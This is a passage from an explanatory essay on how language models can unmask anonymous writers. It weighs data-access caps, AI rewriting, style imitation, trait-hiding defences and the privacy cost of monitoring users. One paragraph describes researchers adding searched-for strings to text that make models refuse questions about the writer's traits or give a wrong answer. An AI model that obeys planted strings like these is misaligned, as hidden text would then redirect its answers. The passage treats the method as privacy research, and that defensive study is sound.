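Lermen and colleagues consider restricting access to data the most effective short-term measure. A forum can cap how many posts a program may download, look for automated scraping and stop offering bulk exports. Unlike safeguards on an AI company's own servers, these limits also help against open models, whose guardrails users can remove.

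The limits protect people less when the searcher already has a suspect. With a cap of 2,000 posts a day, someone trying to match an anonymous post against 10,000 forum users with 100 posts each would need 500 days to collect the posts. If the manager already suspects one nurse, downloading her 100 posts would use a twentieth of one day's allowance.

Shrinking the pool of candidates also makes the people who remain easier to find. When Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories in two and tried to match the halves, recall fell by roughly the same amount each time the pool grew tenfold. Extending that trend to a million candidates gives about 35% recall at 90% precision, though they call this a coarse extrapolation.

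The researchers also estimate that if only one anonymous account in 10,000 had a match in the pool, the method could still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. To do that, it could wrongly match at most about one in a million of the accounts that have no match. This estimate deserves more caution because the researchers had 5,000 such accounts, far too few to measure so low a rate. The 9% figure probably depends on their having seen no false matches at the strictest settings.

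Limiting data or deleting old posts can't undo what existing models have already learned. Strict data limits would also obstruct legitimate research, such as a study of dialect across thousands of posts.

### Protecting the text itself

The nurse could instead ask an AI model to reword her post. Desai and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style less identifiable while keeping the content. They made two rewrites of each text and averaged the results.

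| Texts | Model naming the author | Original | Rewritten | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | about 41% | about 15% | more than 60% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% | 38% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% | 31% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% | 15% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% | 10% |

Rewriting probably had little effect on papers because a paper's subject can reveal who wrote it, whatever the wording. Opus 5.5 also still identified most stories by writers it rated as very familiar, naming the author of 32 out of 34 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Desai and colleagues didn't run this test with Fable 5.2, which names nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, so the figures may understate the current risk.

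Letting AI write the whole text may hide the author better. A specialised detector labelled 770 of the 1,559 public reviews as AI-generated, and models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of those. But this wasn't an experiment, and the rate may be low partly because reviewers who have AI write their reviews are less well known. The nurse also risks readers noticing that AI wrote her post and deciding that the medication errors are made up.

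Imitating another writer's style is riskier still, because a model may attribute the text to that writer. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users, given only their usernames and communities, and then asked it who had written the imitations. For 74 of the 166 accounts that were very familiar to the model and that it had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the imitated user. A nurse who wrote a post in a colleague's style to hide her identity could get that colleague sacked.

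Other defences aim to hide traits instead of names. Yan and colleagues combine two methods. The first uses a model to find the words that most influence a guess about a trait and explain the reasoning behind the guess, then rewrites those parts of the text. The second adds a short string that makes a model likely to refuse questions about the writer's traits. Together, the methods cut the accuracy of open models' guesses from around 50% to below 5%.

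Only the rewriting can be used on closed models, because searching for a suitable string requires the probabilities a model assigns to its next words. Rewriting alone can't prevent lucky guesses about traits with few possible values, such as gender. The manager can also delete the added string before pasting the post. For models that answer anyway, Yan and colleagues search for a string that pushes the model towards a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. That may be harmless for gender, but a false answer about someone's health or religion could do real damage.

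Stronger protection usually makes the text less useful. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) compares five levels of anonymisation and finds that accuracy at inferring private facts falls with each stronger level, while usefulness gradually declines. The pattern was similar across several commercial models, and the middle levels offered the best compromise. The details that identify the nurse's ward may also be the ones an investigator needs.

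Removing personal style also makes an assistant less useful to people who want it to write like them. Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, had Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase tweets for 250 users, guided by each user's earlier tweets. Two AI judges preferred the model's version to the user's own 49.7% of the time. When Claude worked from anonymised profiles, the figure fell to 13.0%, although 94.8% of the meaning survived. A smaller test with human judges showed the same pattern.

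The anonymised profiles had also lost personal details and cultural references, so the change in style can't account for the whole drop. The evaluation covers resemblance and meaning, so it doesn't show how much harder the users became to identify. It is an advantage for the nurse if her post sounds less like her.

### Monitoring users to protect other people

A company that monitors its users to protect people like the nurse will probably collect data about her too. Suppose she pastes her draft into an assistant and asks whether anyone could recognise her. The company's log now contains the link the rule was supposed to keep from her employer, between her account and an anonymous post. Pham and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that a lawsuit could force the company to hand over users' sensitive chats.

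Removing account names from the log may not be enough. Pham and colleagues tested whether a company could link anonymised conversations to users whose earlier conversations it had on file. They converted each conversation into an embedding and looked for the closest match. The conversations were short, with a median of about 50 words from the user.

The method correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of roughly 30 known users of coding assistants, and for up to 10% of 500 to 1,500 known users of a general chatbot. At those settings it also wrongly matched 10% of the users who weren't on file. Tools that neutralised style or replaced identifying details made almost no difference.

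If a manager splits a task across accounts, a company could use the same technique to link them. But the company would then be deanonymizing its own users to prevent deanonymization, and many of the links would be wrong. With 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown users of the general chatbot, it would correctly link about 100 people at best and wrongly link about 100 others.

Monitoring also requires records about the person it protects. To notice that three questions concern the same nurse, and that the answers together nearly identify her, the system has to store what those answers revealed, which amounts to a partial profile of her. The company can reduce the risk by deleting the record within a day or by storing a score instead of the text, but a manager who waits until next week would then start afresh. Desai and colleagues ran DeepSeek only on services that retained no data, which protected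 the people in their study but would also have prevented any later review.

Companies should probably start by checking replies before users receive them, because this needs no lasting record. Keeping longer histories is easier to justify for accounts that submit thousands of profiles than for users who ask a few questions about a forum post.
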